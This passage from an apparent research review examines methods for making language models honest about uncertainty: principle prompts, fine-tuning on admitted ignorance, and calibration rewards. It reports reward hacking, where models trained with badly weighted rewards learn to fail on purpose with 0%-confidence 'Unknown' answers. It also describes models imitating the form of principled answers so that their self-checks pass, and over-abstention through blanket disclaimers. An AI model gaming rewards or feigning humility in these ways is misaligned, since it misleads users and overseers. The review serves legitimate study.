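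Removing the confidence request had the largest effect on coverage, which fell from 0.56 to 0.25 for GPT-5 mini. The false-answer rate also fell, from 0.36 to 0.26, but J dropped from 0.44 to 0.30 because the model withheld many more correct answers. The written confidence figure comes after the decision to answer, so it can't be the self-assessment that Zong and colleagues say guides that decision. Perhaps being able to mark an answer as uncertain, with a figure such as 0.55, makes the model less likely to withhold it.

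Removing the principles raised coverage from 0.56 to 0.68 and lowered J from 0.44 to 0.38. ECE (0.10 with the principles, 0.12 without) and the Brier score hardly changed. In this comparison, the principles improved GPT-5 mini's choice of which answers to withhold but not its confidence figures. In a wider test, they also raised J by 0.06 to 0.17 under all eight combinations of payoffs.

The gain disappeared when the researchers multiplied the payoffs, which should have made no difference. The published shares give the following values of J:

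| Payoffs multiplied by | J without principles | J with principles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Multiplying the payoffs by ten thus raised J more than adding the principles did. The principles made GPT-5 mini abstain more in every row, which reduced coverage. They probably did not make it better at choosing which questions to answer. Zong and colleagues note that all their prompts for this model fall close to a single curve relating abstention to false answers, as expected if the prompts mostly change how often it abstains.

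Zong and colleagues also compared the prompts at equal risk. They used a fifth of the marked answers to set a confidence cutoff meant to keep the false-answer rate below a target. With a 30% target, the cutoff accepted 43% of the remaining answers when the prompt stated only the payoffs for right and wrong answers, 44% when the prompt also rewarded abstention, and 43% when it included the principles as well. With a 20% target, the shares were 20%, 25% and 16%, in the same order. The principles therefore did not make GPT-5 mini's confidence a better filter. The paper reports no AUROC, so these cutoffs are the closest thing to a test of discrimination.

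The evidence for the principles is stronger for the other two models. Adding the principles to the prompt with payoffs raised J from 0.22 to 0.38 for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.49 for Llama. Coverage fell, but the comparison with thresholding suggests that Llama, at least, also got better at choosing which questions to answer. Llama remained overconfident in the answers it gave. Its ECE over those answers dropped from 0.63 to 0.50 because it withheld more of its errors. Its false-answer rate fell by about as much, from 0.65 to 0.52, and the figures imply an average stated confidence of about 98% both with and without the principles.

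The full prompt had a higher J than either version without the principles in 14 of the 15 combinations of five models and three question sets. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified, where adding the principles lowered J from 0.18 to 0.12 because the model withheld too many correct answers. On TriviaQA, where most of the models make few errors, the stronger models' false-answer rates hardly changed.

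Including principles in the prompt may matter more than their content. With no principles, GPT-5 mini's false-answer rate was 0.418. "Always tell the truth" alone lowered it to 0.379, and the principle about reason, clarity and understanding, which has nothing about truth or uncertainty in it, lowered it to 0.383. Zong and colleagues argue that the effects don't come only from adding instructions, since different principles helped most on different measures, but they did not test this directly with a neutral text of similar length. The principle against assumptions without evidence lowered the rate the most of any single principle, to 0.365, but it also raised the share of wrong answers from 0.555 to 0.614 when guesses are included.

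### HonestLLM: principles for questions a model should not simply answer

Principles can also guide the revision of an answer. *HonestLLM* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines honesty as recognising one's limitations, staying objective without pandering to the user, and so avoiding misinformation. Under its principles, a model should give accurate and well-calibrated information, be open about its capabilities and about being an AI, and not be swayed by what the user wants to hear.

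They derived the six kinds of question in HoneSet from these criteria. Some require live information, such as a YouTube channel's current subscriber count. Others contain too little information or a false premise, such as a question asking how to charge a phone by photosynthesis. The rest require specialised professional ability, physical senses, a medium other than text, or human self-awareness.

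Their prompting method has two steps. First, the model examines the question and describes anything confusing about it. Then it receives the question, its original answer and that description, with instructions to state its limitations and still offer useful guidance. If someone asks for e¹⁰, for example, the revised answer should warn that mental arithmetic is unreliable here and suggest a calculator.

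Gao and colleagues tested the prompts on nine models, with another language model as judge. The judge rated the revised answer better than the original in 72% of comparisons for Claude 3 Opus and worse in 14%. For the two smaller Llama 2 models, it rated the revised answer better in 40% of comparisons and worse in 48% and 46%. These models may have been too weak to use their own criticism.

They also fine-tuned models by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable. Training on honesty and helpfulness together had worked poorly, so they split it into two stages. The first stage used pairs of one honest and one dishonest response, leaving out high-scoring ones because a large gap in quality made the difference harder to learn. The second used pairs of honest responses that differed in overall quality. They report gains in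 a combined score for honesty and helpfulness, including 65.3% for Llama 3 8B and 124.7% for Mistral 7B.

Neither of their two evaluation protocols measures calibration, even though calibration is part of their first criterion. One counts how often the judge considers a response honest, and the other scores its explanation, solution and guidance. HoneSet also cannot detect over-abstention, so a model that attached a disclaimer to everything would not lower its honesty score. The researchers assumed a text model without tools. An assistant that can search the web should now look up the subscriber count, and the disclaimer that earned a good score in 2024 would be over-abstention.

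### Reflect: revising answers against written principles

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, developed a more general revision method that works with any list of principles. The model answers with the principles in its prompt, then rates its response from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it writes a critique and a revised answer. A related prompt in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) has the model reason briefly about the principles and then decide whether to revise its response.

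Bell and colleagues chose principles that the models' training had not emphasised. One list of twelve included poetic framing, gentle humour and the Buddhist middle path, as well as "confidence estimation". GPT-4.1 judged how well the responses followed the principles. With this list, revision cut the violation rate from 7.7% to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 mini, from 47.3% to 13.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 4.0% to 2.9% for Mistral 7B. To check GPT-4.1's judgements, Bell and colleagues asked 50 people to rate responses. The raters agreed with GPT-4.1 on whether a response violated a principle in 80% to 90% of cases, about as often as they agreed with one another.

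None of this measures calibration either. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to cause psychological harm by trolling people online. GPT-4.1 mini declines, gives itself 2 out of 5 for confidence estimation, and adds that confidence in support networks and digital literacy is "reasonably high". That addition may satisfy the principle, but nobody checked it against evidence about support networks. Bell and colleagues suspect their judge favours responses that explicitly mention each principle.

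They did measure accuracy, using GPT-4.1 mini and the same twelve principles. On GSM8K, accuracy was 94.7% without the principles and 95.1% with the full method. On 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, it fell from 87.6% to 85.8%. The MMLU score was the same with the principles in the prompt but no revision, so the critique neither caused nor reversed the small loss. The full method used about five times as many tokens as the principles alone.

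Bell and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 revised responses. The model's average rating for following the principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60, even without any principles in the prompt. But Reflect could produce worse final answers with fine-tuned models than with the ordinary model. One explanation they offer is that the fine-tuned models had learned to name the principles and imitate the form of a principled answer, so their self-checks passed responses that needed revision.

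## Fine-tuning on written examples of admitted ignorance and of formal inquiry

A model trained on written admissions of ignorance may learn to recognise questions it can't answer. It may instead learn only the wording, a risk that Bell and colleagues raised for their own fine-tuned models.

### The basic recipe

Whoever writes the examples has to decide which questions the model should decline. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, base this decision on how often the model itself gets each question right. Their recipe has three steps:

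1. Sample several answers to each training question and calculate the share that are right.
2. Label the question "known" if this share reaches a threshold and "unknown" if it does not.
3. Fine-tune the model to give one of its own right answers to each known question, and to apologise for being unable to answer each unknown one.

The training examples contain no facts that are new to the model, because it has already produced every answer it learns to give. In principle, the training changes only which questions the model answers.

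The threshold for counting a question as known determines which answers the model is trained to give. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model has to name a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*, and it says "Gimli" in three of ten attempts. Yang and colleagues count this question as known, so the basic version of the recipe trains the model to answer "Gimli" outright, although it usually gets the question wrong.

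Two variants keep more of the information in the success rate. One puts a statement of confidence before the answer, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not completely sure about this". The other uses all ten attempts as training examples but replaces each wrong answer with an apology, so "Gimli" appears three times and an apology seven times. A model that imitated this mixture perfectly would be most likely to apologize, so it would decline the question in a test that always takes the most likely response. At the same 30% success rate, the original method thus produces a flat answer, the first variant a hedged answer and the second an abstention.

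Yang and colleagues applied these methods to Llama 2 Chat models, using 8,000 questions from TriviaQA. To measure the effect, they compared each question's outcome before and after training. Their prudence score covers the questions that the model gets right neither before nor after training, and gives the share of these that it declines afterwards. The over-conservativeness score is the share of previously right answers that it now withholds:

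$$S_{\text{prudence}} = \frac{\text{never right, declined after}}{\text{never right}}, \qquad S_{\text{over-cons.}} = \frac{\text{right before, declined after}}{\text{right before}}.$$

An overall honesty score combines the two:

$$S_{\text{honesty}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(S_{\text{prudence}} + 1 - S_{\text{over-cons.}}\bigr).$$

A model that never declines gets an honesty score of 0.5, and so does one that always declines, so a score of 0.5 shows no skill at deciding when to decline. Suppose fine-tuning makes the ten-question model withhold three of its four errors and one of its six right answers, and changes nothing else. Its prudence is then 0.75, its over-conservativeness 0.17 and its honesty score 0.79. Doubling the honesty score and subtracting 1 gives 0.58, the same as its abstention quality J.

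The two measures can differ when fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. J depends on what the trained model would answer if it had to guess, while Yang and colleagues use the model's answer from before training. If training makes the model forget a fact, it is then right to decline the question, but the over-conservativeness score still counts the refusal as over-conservative. Yang and colleagues measure accuracy separately to detect such losses.

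They report that prompting alone was not enough, and that fine-tuning markedly raised the honesty score without much loss of helpfulness. They also noticed that a trained model occasionally apologised for not knowing and then gave the correct answer in the same response. In those cases, at least, the model had learned to say it didn't know, but not to recognise when it did know.

The labels also describe only one version of a model, so developers who train it further have to sample its answers again or risk teaching it to decline questions it can now answer.

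### R-Tuning against a simple threshold

*R-Tuning* (2024) and Cheng and colleagues' *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) are other early versions of this method. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used R-Tuning as a baseline for newer methods in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, but they did not test Cheng and colleagues' method or the one from *Alignment for Honesty*.

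In Zhang and colleagues' version of R-Tuning, every training response contains the correct answer from the dataset, followed by "I am sure" if the starting model answered the question correctly and "I am unsure" if it did not. The model therefore also learns to give the correct answers to questions it got wrong before training. This could teach it some new facts, but it also trains the model to produce answers it doesn't know. In the tests, they counted "I am unsure" as an abstention.

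They compared R-Tuning with a method that leaves the starting model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers. For each comparison, they set the confidence cutoff so that both methods answered the same number of questions. They measured confidence in two main ways. The first, semantic entropy, involves generating ten more answers to the question and using a program to group them by meaning. Confidence is lower when the answers are spread more widely across different meanings. The second uses a probe that reads the model's activations at the end of its response.

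The tests used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) and three sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages over the three models.

| Questions | Coverage | False-answer rate, R-Tuning | False-answer rate, semantic entropy | False-answer rate, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 45.7% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| PopQA | 21.7% | 29.0% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
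| TriviaQA | 60.9% | 14.5% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Average | 42.7% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% |

R-Tuning made more errors than the semantic-entropy cutoff in all nine combinations of model and question set, and more than the probe in eight. Each model was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset, which should have favored R-Tuning. A developer who cared only about the error rate would have done better to filter the model's answers instead of fine-tuning it.

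The R-Tuned models may just have answered worse, rather than learned poor judgment of their own limits. The training responses, as the paper describes them, contain no reasoning, whereas the untuned models reasoned before they answered. Zhang and colleagues separate answer quality from the choice of which answers to withhold, but only for a newer method that uses reinforcement learning. An R-Tuned model is also easier to use than the alternatives, since it needs no extra samples and no access to activations.

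The filter does have a practical advantage, because its operator can move the cutoff at any time. After R-Tuning, Qwen2.5 answered 15% of the PopQA questions and Llama answered 74% of the TriviaQA questions, and a developer who wants a different rate has no setting to adjust. Zhang and colleagues' own method keeps the rate adjustable by training the model only for accuracy and filtering its answers afterwards.

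*Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling*, by Zheng and colleagues, uses confidence labels differently, pairing fast, labeled answers with slower checking. Such a system can become more accurate because the slower step corrects mistakes, even if the labels are poor. One could test the labels by applying the same amount of checking to randomly chosen answers and seeing whether fewer errors get corrected.

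### Certificates that name what is missing

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models*, trains a model to fill in a form instead of saying "I don't know", which doesn't help a user find the answer. The form's four fields are the gap in the model's knowledge, the concepts an answer would require, a search query that might find them, and the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that it doesn't know.

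If someone asks how a bee-killing virus would affect almond prices, the form might name the link between bee disease and crop markets as the gap. It might also list pollination rates and price elasticity as required concepts, and suggest a search for past bee losses and almond harvests. A user or a search system could act on that.

Sahoo trained Qwen3-14B to complete the form by reinforcement learning, not on written examples. The reward for a valid form is

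$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{query}} + 0.3\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{n}{3}\right) + 0.2,$$

where n is the number of concepts listed and $r_{\text{query}}$ measures the overlap in wording between the search query and a list of reference concepts. An invalid form earns nothing. The model can therefore get 0.5 out of 1 by naming any three concepts in the right format, whether or not they are relevant.

It learned those parts of the task almost perfectly. On 735 test questions, 99.5% of the forms were valid and nearly all listed at least three concepts. The average overlap between query and reference was only 0.18, so the average reward must have been about 0.59, of which about 0.50 came from format and counting. In a direct comparison on 100 questions, a similar overlap score rose from 0.0421 before training to 0.0436 after, and it improved on 27 of the questions.

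Despite the word "calibration" in the title, neither the reward nor the evaluation uses the confidence figure. The paper also doesn't test whether the model fills in the form only when it should, so the evaluation wouldn't penalize a model for responding to "What is two plus two?" with a certificate of ignorance. Qwen3-14B itself wrote the training and test questions by combining pairs of questions from fields such as medicine and economics. Sahoo kept the questions that Qwen3-14B rated as likely enough to be beyond a model's knowledge, but doesn't report checking whether the model could answer them.

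Sahoo also offers evidence from a classifier that measures how much a model's answers change when the question is rephrased. It sorts questions into three classes: known, known to be unknown, and "unknown unknowns". It was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On the test questions it assigned an average probability of 0.389 to the last class, which Sahoo takes as a sign that training had shifted the model's behaviour. But all the test questions belonged to that class, so any working classifier should assign it an average probability above a third. Without a figure for the untrained model, the result doesn't show whether training had any effect.

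### Pramana and the six phases of inquiry

A template for admitting ignorance applies only once the model has decided that it doesn't know. In *Pramana*, Sathish (2026) tries to teach the whole procedure for reaching that decision. The procedure comes from Navya-Nyaya ("new logic"), a medieval school of Indian philosophy that grew out of the much older Nyaya tradition. Nyaya philosophers asked both whether a conclusion follows from its premises and how one came to know those premises. Sathish turns their method into a response with six phases.

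Take a puzzle from the paper. Alice, Bob and Carol each have one pet, and the pets are a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice does not have the cat. Bob has the dog. A response in the required form would go roughly as follows:

1. *Samshaya* (doubt). The model says what kind of uncertainty it faces, choosing from five types. Here several people share the property of having a pet, so it is unclear who has which.
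2. *Pramana* (sources of knowledge). It sorts its evidence into four kinds. The two clues count as perception, which may include only what the problem states. That Alice can't have the dog, because Bob has it, is an inference. The model may also compare the puzzle with similar ones it has seen, and it cites a general principle as testimony: when all options but one are impossible, the remaining one holds.
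3. *Pancha avayava* (the five-part argument). The thesis is that Alice has the fish. The reason is that she has neither the cat nor the dog. Next comes a universal rule with a concrete example: wherever only one option remains, that option holds, as when a coin that is not in the left hand must be in the right. The model applies the rule to Alice and restates the thesis as its conclusion.
4. *Tarka* (testing the opposite). Suppose Alice does not have the fish. Then she has the cat, which contradicts the first clue, or the dog, which is Bob's.
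5. *Hetvabhasa* (checking for fallacies). The model goes through five kinds of bad reason, including circular arguments, premises that need as much proof as the conclusion, and reasons that support the opposite.
6. *Nirnaya* (conclusion). The model gives its answer, that Alice has the fish, Bob the dog and Carol the cat, and marks it as "Definitive Knowledge".

The last phase can instead end in "Hypothesis Requiring Verification". If the puzzle left out the clue about Bob, four arrangements would fit, so the model would have good reason to abstain. It should say that it can't yet tell and name the evidence it needs. The form also has a field for high, medium or low confidence.

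The procedure helps only if the model carries out each step properly. Sathish illustrates the fourth phase with the same names and pets, and supports the conclusion that Alice has the cat by arguing that otherwise nobody would. That is false in the puzzle above, where Carol has the cat. Evidently, a response can include a test of the opposite conclusion, in the right place and format, and still confirm a wrong answer.

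### What the Pramana experiments found

Sathish first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 handwritten solutions, then the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on a set of 55. The problems were small logic puzzles involving elimination, ordering or true-or-false conditions. Each run used a fifth of its examples for validation, leaving 44 to train the larger model. Training that model took 17 minutes and cost less than a dollar.

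Five of the 55 solutions are deliberately bad, including one that claims definitive knowledge without adequate grounds. Sathish labels them as negative examples for possible later training that contrasts good solutions with bad ones, but they seem to have been included in the ordinary fine-tuning with the rest. Fine-tuning on a bad example in this way, without a warning, teaches the model to make the same mistake.

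The 8B model solved all ten test problems, but only four of its responses followed the six-phase format. The 3B model solved five, and four of its responses followed the format. Sathish concludes that the model learned the content of the method before its form. Other results in the same paper make that conclusion hard to accept.

| Test of the 8B model | Limit on length | Right answers | Correct format |
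|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, after training | long enough for about 3,300 tokens | 100% | 40% |
| Breakdown by type of problem | not stated | 40% | 40% |
| Direct comparison, before training | 256 tokens | 40% | 0% |
| Direct comparison, after training | 256 tokens | 40% | 0% |
| Best of four prompt and sampling settings, after training | 128 tokens | 30% | 0% |

The direct comparison shows no gain in accuracy from training, but it doesn't establish whether training helped. Responses in the six-phase format usually run to more than 3,000 tokens, and the token limit cut them off long before the conclusion.

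The breakdown by type of problem is more damaging because it adds up to four right answers, not ten, on the ten problems it covers: two of two on set operations, one of two on deductions with several steps, one of three on constraint puzzles such as the one about pets, and none on the two true-or-false problems or the single ordering problem.

Judging by the published confidence intervals, the accuracy figures probably cover only the four responses that a program could read and leave out the six in the wrong format. The 95% interval for the 100% figure runs from 51% to 100%. The formula that reproduces the paper's interval for correct format gives exactly this range for four right answers out of four, but 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. The 3B model's interval, 15% to 85%, likewise fits two out of four and not five out of ten.

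If so, the 8B model got at least four of the ten problems right, and its results on the other six are unknown. Sathish contradicts this paper's own account of the results, saying in one place that responses in the wrong format still contained right answers and in another that format and correctness went together perfectly. Two of the ten test problems also have the same identifiers as problems in the set of 20 handwritten solutions, and the paper doesn't show that training excluded them.

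Of the responses that failed on format, two skipped the check for fallacies and one left out the conclusion, where the model is supposed to say whether it has knowledge or only a hypothesis. Two others invented types of doubt that resemble the Sanskrit terms but are not on the list of five, so the model had learned how the vocabulary sounds but not which terms exist. The prompt's template may also have confused the model, since it gives three of the five fallacies different names from those in the training examples.

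The results section reports neither calibration nor abstention, which is the paper's largest gap on the question of honesty. Sathish doesn't compare the high, medium and low confidence labels with the share of right answers, or count how often the model chose "Hypothesis Requiring Verification". The paper leaves testing on questions where "insufficient evidence" is the right conclusion to future work. A modest test would be to remove a clue from half of the puzzles and see whether the model changes its verdict on those and only those. Until someone does this, there is no experimental evidence for or against the claim that Pramana teaches epistemic humility.

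### The boundary or the wording

To find out what a model learns by imitation, researchers need to keep the wording the same and change only how it relates to the model's knowledge. Cacioli did this with Gemma 3 4B, the small model that reported near-maximum confidence in almost every trivia answer.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, counted how many matched the answer key, and turned that count into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The training examples paired the model's most common answer with this target. The model therefore learns to state its success rate, as in Yang and colleagues' percentage variant. Cacioli describes the method as teaching the model its self-consistency, but a model that repeats the same mistake ten times is perfectly consistent and gets a target of 5%.

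Before collecting any evaluation data, Cacioli registered a plan with a stopping rule. To avoid training the model on false answers, the plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. Discrimination fell almost to chance and accuracy dropped, so the plan failed by its own standard and met the condition for stopping.

The filter had removed the examples of doubt. Gemma got 963 of the 2,000 questions right in all ten attempts and 729 wrong in all ten, leaving only 308 in between. With the questions Gemma usually got wrong removed, nearly every remaining confidence target was close to 95%, and the model could match them by giving 95% every time. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy of the model on the same answers with the confidence figures shuffled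 among them.

| Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 new trivia questions | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of answers with near-maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% | 0.554 | 97.7% |
| Registered plan, with the filter | 49.6% | 0.509 | 98.4% |
| All questions | 49.7% | 0.774 | 49.8% |
| All questions, figures shuffled | n/a | 0.501 | n/a |

Both copies of the model were trained on the same number of expressions of doubt, in the same format. One copy's examples had the confidence figures shuffled among the questions, and its confidence was useless on new questions. The other copy's examples kept each figure with its own question, and its confidence became much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Imitation can therefore teach a model more than the wording of doubt, provided that the examples contain doubt and attach it to the right questions.

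The model learned a crude version of the boundary, putting almost every answer at either 5% or 95%. Of the answers at 95%, 77.1% were right, and of those at 5%, 22.3% were. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.17, well below the roughly 0.4 of a model that is almost always near certain and right 57% of the time. Reading "95%" as 77% and "5%" as 22% would make the confidence levels well calibrated without further training. If the model withheld its 5% answers, it would answer half of the questions, with a false-answer rate of 23% and a J of about 0.55.

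But the trained model answered 7.5 percentage points fewer questions correctly. Filtering the false answers out of the training data did not reduce this loss, so something else about the training must have caused it.

Cacioli's result also suggests how the other frameworks could fail. Every question in Sahoo's training set is supposed to be unanswerable, so the model has no examples that show when to answer normally. Pramana has the opposite problem if most of its worked solutions end in definitive knowledge, which is likely because its puzzles have known answers. A model that imitates these solutions could learn to write "Definitive Knowledge" at the end of every response, just as Gemma learned to write "95%".

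The gain was much smaller outside trivia. On 498 MMLU questions, Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Its measured accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, probably in large part because the trained model wrote its answers in a different format and Cacioli had to use a different program to read them. Training on trivia is unlikely to have taught it that much about academic subjects. The shuffled control is of little help here because the program could read only 66 of its 498 responses.

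Even on trivia, Gemma may have learned which questions are hard in general rather than which ones it can answer. The same doubt applies to Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK). One could test this by training a second copy of Gemma on another model's success rates and checking whether that copy's confidence predicted Gemma's errors on new questions equally well. The P(IK) results suggest that general difficulty would explain much of the gain, though perhaps not all of it.

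## Reinforcement learning that scores the stated confidence

Cacioli's fine-tuning tied confidence figures to the right questions, but it needed a target figure for every training example. With reinforcement learning, the model generates its own figure and the reward function scores it against the outcome.

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards only correctness, so it encourages guessing, as most benchmarks do. Any confidence stated beside the answer has no effect on the reward. As training makes committed answers more probable, a confident tone probably becomes more common too. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.37, equal to its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores it would get by claiming certainty every time.

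### Proper scoring rules as rewards

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Let p be that chance, q the stated confidence, and o the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The Brier score is proper because its expected value is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when q equals p. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference between q and o, a model with a 60% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.6 − 0.2q, and would do best to state 100%.

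Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is correctness minus the squared confidence error:

$$R = o - (q-o)^2.$$

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one −q². Averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If the true chance is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, stating 1 earns 0.20 and stating 0 earns 0. The paper's main theorem follows from the same formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. A model that states q = p earns p² on average, so it does best to give the answer most likely to be right, which means that in theory accuracy and calibration don't compete.

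RLCR is closely related to the confidence-target rule. Multiply that rule's payoffs by 1 − t, so that at target t a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention earns 0. A model with stated confidence q should answer at every target below q. Adding up its payoffs over those targets gives

$$2\int_0^q (o-t)\,dt = 2oq - q^2 = o-(q-o)^2,$$

where the factor of 2 only changes the scale. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, point out this equivalence. RLCR thus trains a model for all possible penalties at once, and the user can choose a cutoff afterwards.

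### How a reward can favour wrong answers

Two methods that preceded RLCR scored only the stated confidence. *SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) first fine-tuned the model on its measured success rates, then used the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic score with its extreme values cut off. If nothing else in the reward depends on the answer, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

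Damani and colleagues showed this with an adapted version of the two methods. They rewarded a model already trained for accuracy with the Brier score alone. The model soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. Training only the part of the response after the answer prevents this collapse, and Damani and colleagues credit *Rewarding Doubt* with showing this.

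Adding a point for correctness removes the temptation only if the point outweighs the penalty for low confidence in a right answer. With a log score, the reward is 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right that honestly states 60% expects

$$0.6(1+\ln 0.6) + 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx -0.07.$$

A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than the honest attempt earns. Because ln q has no lower limit as q approaches 0, no fixed bonus for correctness can prevent this at every confidence level. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded score. Even a bounded score fails if it carries too much weight. If the squared error counts double, the deliberately wrong answer earns a higher score on average whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

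Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a more exact condition in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A proper score gives the model no incentive to give up if a right answer at the lowest confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer at the same confidence. RLCR just meets this condition, because both earn 0. The penalty for a confident error can be unlimited as long as the condition holds.

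They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards to see whether models exploit the loophole. The table gives accuracy on questions they classed as easy or hard. In the modified HotpotQA, as in the version Damani and colleagues used, some questions are missing paragraphs needed to answer them.

| Reward | Giving up pays when the chance is below | BigMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
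|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 32.3% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | never | 31.2% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Squared error counted twice | 50% | 31.9% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 65% | 27.5% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the squared error in the reward more than halved accuracy on hard questions but cut it by only about a sixth on easy ones. The model had learned to fail selectively, on questions where failing earned more reward. Some of its responses were "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which a reader could mistake for humility. On BigMath, the same reward did almost no harm, although the model got only a third of the hard problems right. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained the 7B model on HotpotQA with a log score. Its accuracy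 was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. A developer therefore can't conclude from one successful run that a reward is safe.

Passing the theoretical test doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and log scores, never rewards giving up more than trying, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems fell from 53.1% to 33.1% with it, possibly because it adds very little reward for trying when success is unlikely. RLCR has a milder form of this weakness. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to its expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. Under a reward for correctness alone, both improvements add 0.10.

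### Results on HotpotQA and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer and a confidence score. It produced 32 responses to each question, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

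They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other question sets: SimpleQA, TriviaQA, GPQA, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
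|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error while accuracy stayed almost the same, so greater knowledge can't explain the improvement. AUROC also rose from chance to 0.69, which the model couldn't have achieved just by lowering its confidence across the board.

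The out-of-domain ECE overstates the RLCR model's gain. If the model gave the same answers but always stated 50% confidence, its average ECE over the six sets would be 0.23, barely worse than its actual 0.21. So most of the drop from 0.46 could come from no longer stating near-certain confidence. The AUROC of 0.68 is stronger evidence of a real gain.

On CommonsenseQA, the model got 91% of the questions right but had an ECE of 0.30, which at that accuracy must come mainly from underconfidence. On SimpleQA, it got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34, due to overconfidence. Its stated confidence seems to have stayed too close to the middle of the scale, perhaps because it got about 44% of answers right on held-out questions like those it trained on. Its AUROC ranged from 0.74 on GSM8K to 0.55 on GPQA, where its confidence was almost no guide to which answers were right.

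In one of the paper's SimpleQA examples, the question is who won an oceanography prize in 2018. The ordinary model gives the wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gives a wrong name, but with 25% confidence and a note that the name isn't well known in the field. The user gets a useful warning but still a false answer, because RLCR doesn't train the model to withhold answers.

Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence figures were consistent with each other. They sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. At most one can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, though closer to 100% than the ordinary model's totals.

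### Results on mathematics

In a second experiment, they trained the same model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The written analyses stayed generic, so they also tried a warm-up, fine-tuning the model on DeepSeek-R1's critiques of 500 solutions before the reinforcement learning. The out-of-domain figures cover five sets of questions outside mathematics.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
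|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
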